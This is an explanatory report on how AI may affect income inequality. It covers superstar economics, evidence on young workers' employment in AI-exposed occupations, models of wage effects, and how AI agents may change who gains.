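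A better seller earns more from each buyer, so serving more buyers is worthwhile, and the two advantages multiply. When each seller picks the most profitable number of buyers, income is proportional to *q* raised to the power *b*/(*b* − 1).

| *b* (how steeply costs rise with more buyers) | Power of *q* | Extra income for a seller who is 5% better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 16% |
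| 1.1 | 11 | 71% |
| 1.05 | 21 | 179% |

The difference in talent is the same in every row, and only the cost of reaching more people changes. A new technology can therefore make incomes much less equal without changing anyone's ability. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) applies Rosen's argument to digital products, where one successful product can serve a huge number of users cheaply. A bigger market may then widen the gap between producers instead of giving more of them a living.

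### Television and local stars

Rosen's theory is hard to test directly because nobody has a good measure of talent. In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, the economist Felix Koenig (2021) instead studied what happened to entertainers' pay when television suddenly enlarged their audiences. Successful American entertainers had typically performed live to a few hundred people, and television gave them audiences about ten times as large. Early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so a city that got a station also got its own stars, such as Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show in Los Angeles.

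Koenig compared 722 local labour markets as stations opened, using census records from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers.

| Pay level among all US earners | Effect of a local station on the number of entertainers at that level |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | Doubled, from about 4% of entertainers to 8% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Rose by about half, but this could be chance |
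| 90th to 95th percentile | Rose slightly |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fell |
| Bottom quarter | Rose |

Television also reduced the total number of entertainment jobs. Areas that could receive a signal lost about 13 per cent of them, including areas where nobody filmed any shows. The true loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 per cent.

Several checks suggest that stations did not simply open in places where top pay was about to rise anyway. The government set the order of launches mainly by fixed features of each place, such as its population. In 1948 it unexpectedly stopped issuing licences for four years, after finding an error in its model of how signals travel. Entertainers in places that narrowly missed getting a station made no similar gains, and neither did doctors, engineers and managers in places that got one. Videotape arrived in 1956 and let producers film for the whole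 country from a few centres, and by 1970 the local effect had disappeared. Pandit reportedly went back to teaching the piano and playing at events such as mall openings.

These results are good evidence that a larger audience can concentrate pay at the top, but weaker evidence for Rosen's claim about small differences in talent, because Koenig could not tell how much more talented the stars were. When he traced the television stars of 1950 back to the 1940 census, about 60 per cent had already been in the top tenth for pay, so television mostly favoured people who were already successful.

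But success may not reflect talent. In *Stardom and Talent*, Moshe Adler (2005) notes that economists disagree about how the two are related. In his theory, stars can emerge among equally talented artists because people enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can discuss it with others. An artist who is better known early on can therefore attract more fans and become better known still.

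### Twelve advisers and a thousand clients

AI could extend the reach of the most capable people, as television did, but it could also help their competitors catch up. An example shows how the two effects interact.

Suppose 1,000 clients each want one adviser, and each values advice at $100 times its quality. One adviser has a quality of 1.00, one has 0.95 and ten have 0.90. Each can serve 100 clients, or 1,200 in total, so the ten weakest compete until their fee falls to zero, where zero means no more than they could earn in another job. Clients can then get advice worth $90 for free, so the second-best adviser can charge $5 for advice worth $95, and the best can charge $10 for advice worth $100. With 100 clients each, the best adviser earns $1,000, twice the second-best's $500, while being about 5 per cent better.

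Now suppose AI handles so much routine work that any adviser could serve all 1,000 clients. The second-best adviser would rather take every client for almost nothing than have none, so the best adviser can charge only $5. But the best adviser gets all the clients and earns $5,000, while everyone else earns nothing.

If AI also lifts everyone else's quality to 0.99, the best adviser can charge only $1 and earns $1,000, as before. The others still earn nothing, including the second-best adviser, who used to earn $500.

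| What AI does | Best adviser earns | Second-best earns | Each of the other ten earns | Value to each client after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | $500 | $0 | $90 |
| Lifts the others to 0.99 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $99 |
| Lets everyone serve 1,000 clients | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $95 |
| Does both | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $99 |
| Lets only the best adviser serve 1,000 | $9,000 | $500 | $0 | $90 |

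In every row, the best adviser's income is

$100 × number of clients × quality edge,

where the edge is measured against the best competitor with room for another client. Income at the top therefore rises if AI multiplies the number of clients by more than it divides the edge. When AI does both, the best adviser has ten times as many clients and a tenth of the edge, so the two effects cancel out.

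The last row shows why unequal access to AI matters. If only the best adviser can serve more people, the competitors with spare capacity are still those at 0.90, so the fee stays at $10. The best adviser serves 900 clients and leaves 100 to the second-best. Giving every adviser the same AI cuts the best adviser's income from $9,000 to $5,000. Clients benefit, but the second-best adviser earns nothing.

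In every case, clients do at least as well as they did without AI. A service market can therefore become much less equal for sellers while it improves for buyers.

Most experiments with a fixed task found that AI improves the work of weak performers, which in this example would shrink the best adviser's edge. But participants could not take over one another's customers, so these experiments provide little evidence of how AI affects the number of customers each person serves. In lecture slides, the economist Luis Garicano predicts different results for different kinds of AI. If AI has only basic knowledge but can work alone, it replaces juniors and lets top experts apply their judgement cheaply to many more cases. If it has expert knowledge but can only assist people, it makes their skills more equal. If it has expert knowledge and can work alone, he expects it to displace people on a large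 scale.

### Work the model does not describe

Many jobs fail one of Rosen's conditions. A plumber can mend only one sink at a time, however good AI is at diagnosing leaks, and most customers want someone who lives nearby. According to *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, American actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while truck drivers at the 90th percentile earn 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver.

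Workers can also serve fewer people when their work is personal or licensed. A therapist's clients pay partly for that therapist's attention, and one person can't attend to thousands of clients. If the law requires a doctor or lawyer to take responsibility for every case, the time they need to review each one limits how many they can accept, even if AI does all the preparation. Licences also keep competitors out, which can keep pay higher for ordinary members of a profession as well as its stars.

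The superstar effect also disappears when two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one, Koenig told the American Economic Association (*Testing the "superstar hypothesis"*, 2023). An employer could then hire the two mediocre people, so the better worker can earn at most twice as much as either of them. This probably holds for much data entry and warehouse work, but not for comedy.

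AI could change which jobs meet Rosen's conditions. A tutor who now teaches a few students face to face could reach millions if an AI tutor used their explanations. But AI could also reduce the premium that brilliant people earn, because thousands of AI attempts might do as well as one brilliant person when answers are easy to check.

### The pay of top AI researchers

The people who build AI are among the clearest candidates for superstar pay. Epoch AI roughly estimates that postdoctoral researchers earn about $50,000 a year, while the best-paid researchers at leading AI companies earn over $30 million and their ordinary colleagues earn around $1 million.

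Epoch AI thinks both of Rosen's conditions hold for AI researchers. A handful of models serves almost a billion ChatGPT users, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Quantity is also a poor substitute for quality, because even the largest companies have the computing power for only a limited number of big experiments. Suppose a company can run ten, and an outstanding researcher learns something useful from three of them while a very good one learns from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn from the same two.

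If this theory is right, someone paid 100 times as much as a colleague may be only slightly better at research. Epoch AI acknowledges that it cannot test the theory because it has no good measure of researchers' quality. It also lists other reasons for high pay. Companies that believe they are in a race may pay almost anything for a small advantage, many top researchers also manage teams, and some know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run.

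Reports from China support the last of these reasons. According to an article on the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), companies are really competing for "recipes", or knowledge of which data, model sizes and training methods work. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so hiring someone who has seen the results can be cheaper than repeating it. One recruiter estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead the training of a large model. The extra pay for knowing secrets should fade as people change jobs and the secrets spread, but pay for rare talent could stay high.

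The amounts are uncertain because they come largely from recruiters and the trade press. Wallstreetcn reports that a few people on each company's model team earn over 100 million yuan a year, but ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts pay packages for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer figures for an earlier period. It matches the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau data on their jobs and pay. All amounts are in 2015 dollars.

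| Earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| In industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| In universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Absolute gap | $294,000 | $1,548,000 |

Top pay in industry more than tripled, while average pay rose far less. The average went from $120,000 in 2001–2010 to $158,000 in 2011–2021 among men, and from $88,000 to $113,000 among women. Rosen's model predicts this pattern, although a race between companies or a premium for secrets could also produce it. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover the most intense competition for researchers. They also concern people who build AI, whose market grew because others started using it, so they don't show whether AI tools will create superstars among lawyers or designers.

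A growing number of researchers left universities, mostly for large, established firms rather than start-ups. Akcigit and colleagues found that those who left permanently then wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtained several times as many patents. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that leading firms are taking a rising share of AI hires. A gifted researcher is worth more to a firm that can afford the experiments, so part of the researcher's pay depends on computing power that the firm owns.

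### When skill becomes common

Complementary assets are scarce things that gain value as AI gets cheaper, such as computing power, data, loyal customers and a trusted name. If AI makes skill common, employers have less reason to pay extra for it, and the owners of whatever is still scarce may collect that money instead.

In the adviser example, suppose all twelve advisers have a quality of 0.90 alone and 0.99 with an AI system that only one firm sells. Clients would pay up to $9 more for the better advice. Competition leaves the advisers with no profit, so the firm can charge them $9 per client and collect $9,000. The advisers are equally good but no better off. If a second firm sold an equally good system, clients would keep most of the gain.

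Meng and Chen (2026) built a model of the economy around this argument in an early version of *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In the model, AI raises every worker's output by the same amount on the tasks it helps with, about half of what an average worker produces alone. Absolute gaps between workers stay the same, but gaps relative to the average shrink by about a third, so pay within an occupation becomes more equal.

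The profit gap between firms, meanwhile, widens. A firm's profit is proportional to *K* raised to some power, where *K* is its stock of data, computing power and organisational know-how. Meng and Chen estimate that this exponent rises from 0.32 before AI to 0.72 after it. A firm with ten times the assets of a competitor would go from making about twice the competitor's profit to making about five times as much.

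Some of this reaches workers too, because firms share part of their profits through higher pay. Under the model's assumptions, 10 per cent more profit means roughly 2 per cent more pay. Someone at the larger firm would therefore earn about 16 per cent more than an equally skilled worker at the smaller one before AI, and about 39 per cent more afterwards.

In Meng and Chen's calibrated model, the overall effect on inequality is close to zero. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), rises by 0.005. But Meng and Chen chose the model's parameters to reproduce six figures, drawn mostly from other research, and this rise was one of them. When they left it out of the calibration, the Gini fell by 0.009 instead.

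Other reasonable choices also reverse the result. If firms share less of their profits, so that 10 per cent more profit raises pay by only 0.7 per cent, the Gini falls by 0.012. How much a firm's assets will matter after AI is also uncertain. One of the two outside studies that Meng and Chen used to check their estimate implies a much smaller role for assets, which would make AI reduce inequality in the model.

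The Gini result is also incomplete because it counts only wages. When firms share none of their profits with workers, inequality falls in the model because no worker benefits from being at a rich firm. But the owners then keep all the profits, which the Gini figure leaves out. Wealth could therefore be very unequal even if wages were equal. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that ownership of AI services will be more concentrated than ownership of other capital, which is already more concentrated than skill. If so, the shift of income from workers to owners that Leigh describes would widen gaps in total income even more.

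*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a study by Babina and colleagues which found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster, with the gains concentrated among larger firms. This fits the idea that AI favours firms with more assets, but large firms may also have been better at choosing investments. The study uses data from before ChatGPT, when a firm usually had to build its own AI rather than rent a powerful model by the month.

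In Meng and Chen's model, if firms can get good AI without large investments of their own, for example through free AI models that anyone can run, assets matter less than before and AI reduces wage inequality however much profit firms share. Their December 2026 abstract no longer mentions their model and instead describes young workers' employment.

University degrees could also become more valuable if employers rely on them more because work done with AI shows less about an applicant's skill. Two equally able people could then earn different amounts because only one could afford a degree. Meng and Chen call this the weakest link in their argument, since nobody has tested whether generative AI makes employers ask for more qualifications.

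## What do jobs and pay show so far?

AI can make junior workers more productive and still leave fewer jobs for them. In the United States, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most work, but researchers in Denmark and Australia have found little effect on jobs. Pay has hardly changed in either the American payroll data or the Danish records, so most claims about AI and wage inequality still come from economic models.

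### Why better juniors can mean fewer junior jobs

In most experiments with a fixed task, juniors gained more from AI than seniors, but firms may still hire fewer juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) give two reasons in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. AI takes over some of the simple tasks that juniors used to do, and it speeds up their remaining work, so a firm needs fewer of them to finish it. The only effect in their framework that favours juniors is that they become good enough to take over some tasks from seniors.

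Suppose a law firm needs 100 memos a week and each junior writes 10, so it employs ten juniors. AI then starts writing 30 of the memos by itself and helps each junior write 12.5. The firm now needs 70 ÷ 12.5 = 5.6 juniors. If juniors also take over work from seniors equal to 10 memos a week, it needs 80 ÷ 12.5 = 6.4. Keeping all ten busy would take 125 memos' worth of work a week, which the firm might get if lower prices brought in enough new clients.

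Job adverts offer some support for this account. At firms that had adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adverts for juniors after 2023, with no similar change in adverts for seniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that juniors were getting seniors' tasks instead.

### Young workers on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ over 26 million workers. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could affect.

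Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in other occupations rose by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

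Less exposed occupations took on more young people, so total employment in their age group fell by only about 2 per cent. The 19 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that AI has destroyed that share of entry-level jobs. Employment across all ages rose by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Those who already had jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose them. The change therefore mainly hurt people looking for a first job, who may be only a year or two younger than those hired before them.

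Base pay has changed much less. Starting pay for young people has no clear link with exposure, and among workers who stayed at the same firm, pay after inflation grew only slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. But the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations to estimate whether people mostly hand an occupation's tasks to AI (automation) or work on them with it (augmentation). Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. Augmentation had no clear link with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers in their forties. This is what one would expect if AI replaces junior workers and augments experienced ones, though Claude conversations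 don't show what employers did with the time saved.

### Other explanations for the American gap

Employers had reasons besides AI to hire fewer young people. Interest rates rose from March 2022, and technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may have made juniors harder to train, and the pandemic had disrupted their education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth.

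| Adjustment | Gap in young workers' employment growth, firms tracked since 2018 | Same gap, firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, and excluding computer occupations or technology firms leaves it almost as large. Researchers disagree more about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data, the link with AI remained. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from the two teams' data than from their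 methods.

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, cutting the gap by about half in one sample and by more than two thirds in the other, where the remainder could be due to chance. If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller estimates are better. But AI may be replacing the kind of written, standardised knowledge that degree courses teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35 per cent graduates.

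Part of the fall also reversed an earlier boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 below its 2018 and 2019 level. It had already returned to that level by November 2022, so the end of the boom doesn't explain why the fall continued.

National survey data give the strongest reason for doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, and the survey figure could be due to chance. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public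 administration. American juniors have probably lost some ground in exposed occupations, but 19 per cent is likely too high for the country as a whole.

### Firms that adopt AI

If AI is reducing junior employment, the fall should be largest at firms that use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this with the online résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Only 3.7 per cent of firms had done so by March 2025, but they tended to be large and accounted for about 16 per cent of employment in the data.

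Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 per cent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Comparing juniors with seniors inside each firm gave about the same result, which rules out any shock that hit a whole firm equally, such as a lost contract. As in the payroll data, slower hiring explains most of the fall. Employment fell more for juniors from mid-ranking universities than for those from the most or least prestigious ones.

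The fall in junior hiring began in early 2023, when few firms can have automated much with tools that were a few months old. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over later. If those firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover. But by late 2026, AI agents could do far more than the chatbots of 2023, so some of those expectations may have come true.

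The 9 per cent fall is measured relative to other firms, so it also isn't the share of junior jobs lost overall. Suppose an adopter and another firm would each have employed 100 juniors, but the adopter hires five fewer and those five join the other firm instead. The adopter has 95 juniors and the other firm 105, so the adopter is 9.5 per cent behind, but total junior employment is still 200.

### Denmark, Australia and American graduates

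*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked large surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had encouraged or introduced chatbots, and workers reported that they were more productive. But two years after ChatGPT's release, the study could rule out any average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent. Employers had changed the work itself, for example by adding tasks such as checking AI output. Some chatbot users also moved into better-paid occupations where the tools were more useful, but too few to affect average earnings.

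An average could hide a problem among young workers. In the American payroll data, 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than 10 per cent of workers, and a little over half of them started out in exposed occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall among those exposed young workers would reduce total employment by only about 1 per cent, which a study with a margin of 2 per cent could miss. But an earlier version of the Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found no effect on early-career jobs either.

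Early-career employment fell in exposed Danish occupations, but according to Leigh, firms that adopted chatbots were not responsible for the fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the opposite in the United States. The findings may differ because the studies define adoption differently. A Danish employer that encourages its staff to use a chatbot has done much less than an American firm that recruits specialists to rebuild its operations around AI. The Danish results also stop two years after ChatGPT's release, and the American payroll gap has kept growing since then.

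*AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report by the country's employment department (DEWR), also found no sign of widespread job losses. The department compared 355 occupations from 2015 to 2026 and found slower growth in those more exposed to AI, according to The Daily Aus' *Women, uni grads' jobs at highest risk of AI automation*. The report concluded that the job market for young people and graduates had not deteriorated broadly, but earlier government research had found some employers hiring fewer beginners, as Information Age's *AI not causing mass layoffs in Australia, says govt* notes.

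Recent American college graduates don't seem to be unemployed in larger numbers. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026, when they thought AI use might be common enough to show an effect. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the result.

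This is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a less exposed job counts as employed, so unemployment can stay flat while young people lose access to certain careers. If those careers pay better later on, the lost earnings will appear only after several years.

### Why models of pay disagree

Pay has changed little so far, so economists have turned to economic models. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) predict that AI will reduce wage inequality. Workers in their model have five kinds of skill, choose between occupations and learn on the job. The researchers estimated these choices from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey, then used language models to judge how AI would change each task.

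They distinguish three ways AI can change a task. It can automate the task, make everyone faster at it, or simplify it so that people need less skill to do it well. Simplification lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they couldn't do before. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent and the 90–10 ratio (pay near the top of the range divided by pay near the bottom) falls by 24 per cent. A ratio of 5, for example, would fall to 3.8. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from simplification, while most of the rise in average wages comes from the other two changes.

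Unequal take-up weakens these results. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the ratio falls by only 15 per cent and average wages rise by just 0.3 per cent. In the original version, simplifying tasks also leaves people with less skill on average, because they learn by doing demanding ones.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, expect inequality between occupations to rise instead. They had language models rate how much expertise 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations require, with and without AI. They used these ratings to estimate how much AI would raise workers' productivity in each occupation and how many more people would be able to enter it.

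A small example shows how higher productivity and easier entry pull pay in opposite directions. Suppose customers buy 2 per cent more of a service when its price falls by 1 per cent. If AI makes each worker *a* per cent more productive and draws in *s* per cent more workers, output rises by about *a* + *s* per cent, so the price has to fall by (*a* + *s*)/2 for customers to buy it all. Each worker produces *a* per cent more at that lower price, so pay changes by about

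*a* − (*a* + *s*)/2 = (*a* − *s*)/2.

If productivity rises by 20 per cent, pay rises by 5 per cent when there are 10 per cent more workers, but falls by 5 per cent when there are 30 per cent more.

Productivity gains are largest in occupations that require the most expertise. Few people enter these occupations, because hardly anyone is close to qualifying even with AI's help, so pay rises sharply. Occupations just below the top also become much more productive but face much more competition. At the bottom, AI helps little with the work, but pay rises because some workers leave for better jobs. Overall, inequality rises in Hosseini and Lichtinger's main calculation. In a separate version that follows workers over time, easier entry by itself reduces inequality between occupations by about 9 per cent, and it takes nine years for roughly four fifths of that reduction to occur.

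The two models give partly different results because they measure different gaps. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare occupations. Althoff and Reichardt compare individual workers, including colleagues in the same job, and in experiments AI has often narrowed the performance gap between such colleagues. The models also differ on the effect of productivity gains that don't depend on a worker's skill. These gains barely affect relative pay in Althoff and Reichardt's model, but they favour occupations that already pay well in Hosseini and Lichtinger's.

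Both predictions are only as accurate as their ratings of what AI does to a task, and those ratings came from language models. Licences will also keep people out of some occupations, however simple AI makes the work. A small number of Danish chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations, which is some evidence that entry can become easier, but the same pattern would appear if ambitious people were more likely to use chatbots.

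### Winners and losers in the same job

Average pay in an occupation can also hide opposite changes in individual workers' pay. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model jobs as bundles of tasks that each worker must do together. In their model, when AI takes over one task, workers spend more time on the others. Workers who were best at the automated task lose that advantage, while those who were bad at it no longer have to do it.

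Two clerks might each spend half their time on records and half on customers. One produces $30 an hour on records and $18 on customers, and the other does the reverse, so both average $24. If AI takes over the records and both work only with customers, the first will produce $18 an hour and the second $30. The first may leave for another job at $20, which is still a pay cut. The clerks used to earn the same but would now earn very different amounts, even though their occupation still exists and AI has helped one of them.

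In Freund and Mann's projections, the people who gain most are those who move into office jobs from other work, because these jobs no longer require them to be good at processing information. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, mostly because different people do the work. Data on occupations alone would show that rise but not the losses of the workers who left. But the model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so newcomers don't push down pay as they do in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model. If they did, the gains would probably be smaller.

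This is another reason to be careful with the small average effects on pay in Denmark and the United States. AI may have had very little effect, or gains and losses may have roughly cancelled out.

### Economists with and without assistants

Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang found that, where exposure to AI was greater, economists who had no research assistant came closer to the output of those who had one, but juniors were further behind seniors (EconoTimes, *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap*, 2026). They used publication records from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates of which papers had AI-assisted text, and a survey of 227 academic economists.

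Juniors used AI more than seniors and were more likely to use agents, so take-up can't explain why seniors pulled ahead. Jiang and Wang think seniors got more out of each use. In their model, AI carries out the project, which makes knowing what to study more valuable. Like Benzell and Myers, they find that a gap can narrow at first and then widen as AI improves, in this case at conceptual work.

The study found only weak evidence that AI raised the average number of working papers. Because it measured associations, other changes after ChatGPT's release may have contributed to the results. It measured research output rather than jobs or pay, but universities use publications to decide whom to hire and promote. If economists without assistants are catching up because AI can do an assistant's work, there may be less demand for assistants, and people often work as assistants before starting a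 research career.

### What goes to workers and what goes to owners

Pay can rise while workers' share of income falls, so a study of wages alone can miss a widening gap between workers and owners. Suppose a firm produces $100 of output, pays $60 in wages and leaves $40 for its owners. AI then raises output to $120 and wages to $66. Workers earn 10 per cent more, but their share of the income has fallen from 60 to 55 per cent, and the owners' income has risen by 35 per cent to $54.

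The payroll and hiring studies measure employment and pay, not profits, so they can't show whether this is happening. In Denmark, workers reported benefits from chatbots, but their earnings did not rise. Any gains could have gone to profits, lower prices, better service or an easier working day, and workers may also have overestimated the benefits. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), a summary of the Danish study, calls it an open question whether the productivity gains will eventually reach workers' pay.

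Edlich and Slok (2026) argue that American firms are already keeping the gains from AI. Their paper from the investment company Apollo, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in occupations with heavy Claude use after 2023, with no effect on employment. The fall was larger among the lowest-paid quarter and not significant among top earners. If AI caused this, it widened pay gaps, but the method attributes to AI anything else that slowed pay in those occupations after 2023. The researchers also infer from the slower wage growth that firms kept the money, which is weaker evidence than a rise in profits would be.

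The case that owners will gain most is therefore still mainly a forecast. Leigh bases it partly on a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. A higher return does not help households with nothing to invest, but even a small rise makes a large difference over decades to those that do invest. A household that invests $500,000 and reinvests all its returns has about $1.6 million after 30 years at 4 per cent a year, and about $2.9 million at 6 per cent.

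## What changes when AI acts as an agent instead of an assistant?

Most studies so far concern AI assistants, which suggest a reply or a draft and leave people to finish the work themselves. An AI agent carries out the work, while the person decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result. The person's working hours no longer limit how much gets done, so someone who is good at directing agents could pull much further ahead. Agents can also act against each other, as when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargain over a price.

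### From asking to delegating

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied records from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. The number of people using it each week grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and they gave it larger jobs. In December 2025, about 2 per cent of individual users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 26 per cent did. (An AI model estimated these times from the text of the requests.)

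OpenAI's own staff relied on agents far more than its customers did.

| June 2026 | Individual customers | Business customers | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT and Codex users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Share of AI output that came from Codex, not ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Share of Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

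Nearly 29 per cent of the OpenAI staff who used Codex had five or more agents working at once at some point in the week measured. The median employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours a day, while those of an employee at the 99th percentile ran for about 71. From April to June, running time rose by the most hours among the heaviest users but by a larger percentage among lighter users, so the gap in hours grew while the ratio shrank.

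OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like and have training and expert colleagues, so the way they work may hint at how other people will work if those conditions spread. But running time is a poor measure of useful work, and everyone who wrote the study works for OpenAI or has a contract with it.

### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people's agents by availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can get and use an agent, which depends on price, local law, language and skill. Quality includes how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which tools and data it can reach, and how it tends to behave. An aggressive agent, for example, might do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Quantity is how many agents a person can run.

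Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. Running many agents is more like employing staff than owning a better tool. Agents also compete directly, for instance when they negotiate or bid for their users. Someone with a better bargaining agent can raise the price a neighbour pays, whereas a faster internet connection does the neighbour little harm.

Agents could also narrow gaps. An agent that fills in forms and finds unclaimed benefits would be most useful to people who can't afford an adviser, and a start-up could use agents for work that once needed a large staff. Sharp and colleagues treat both outcomes as possible and don't estimate the size of either effect.

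### Who gains when AI can work alone?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses an economic model to predict that AI able to work alone will mostly benefit the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only give advice will mostly benefit the least knowledgeable.

In their model, people differ in the share of problems they can solve. Each job involves one problem, and nobody knows in advance how hard it will be. Suppose a job earns $100 if the problem is solved and nothing otherwise. People who get stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, but each question takes some of the helper's time, whether or not the helper knows the answer. So it makes sense for less knowledgeable people to take on the jobs and refer the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, who spend all their time on those. Law firms and investment banks work roughly like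 this.

If a worker can solve a share *z* of problems alone, and each question takes a share *h* of the time needed for a full job, one helper can support

1/(*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. When a question takes half as long as a job, a helper can support 4 workers who each solve 50 per cent of their problems, or 20 who each solve 90 per cent.

Unlike AI that can only assist, AI that can work alone can be a worker as well as a helper. Ide and Talamàs assume computing power is plentiful compared with human time. In their charts, a question takes half as long as a job, and knowledge is spread evenly from people who can solve nothing to people who can solve everything. Solving the model for that case gives these earnings for the time it takes to do one job.

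| | Least knowledgeable person earns | Most knowledgeable person earns |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $36 | $158 |
| AI solves 42.5% of problems and can work alone | $27 | $200 |
| AI solves 42.5% of problems and can only assist | $43 | $156 |
| AI solves 85% of problems and can work alone | $43 | $200 |
| AI solves 85% of problems and can only assist | $85 | $124 |

When AI can work alone, the top expert spends all day on problems the agents can't solve. Each problem takes half as long as a full job, so the expert solves two in the time a full job would take and adds $200. The expert keeps the full $200 because agents are plentiful and rent for no more than they would produce by themselves. Before AI, the expert needed human workers, who were scarce enough to demand part of the gain.

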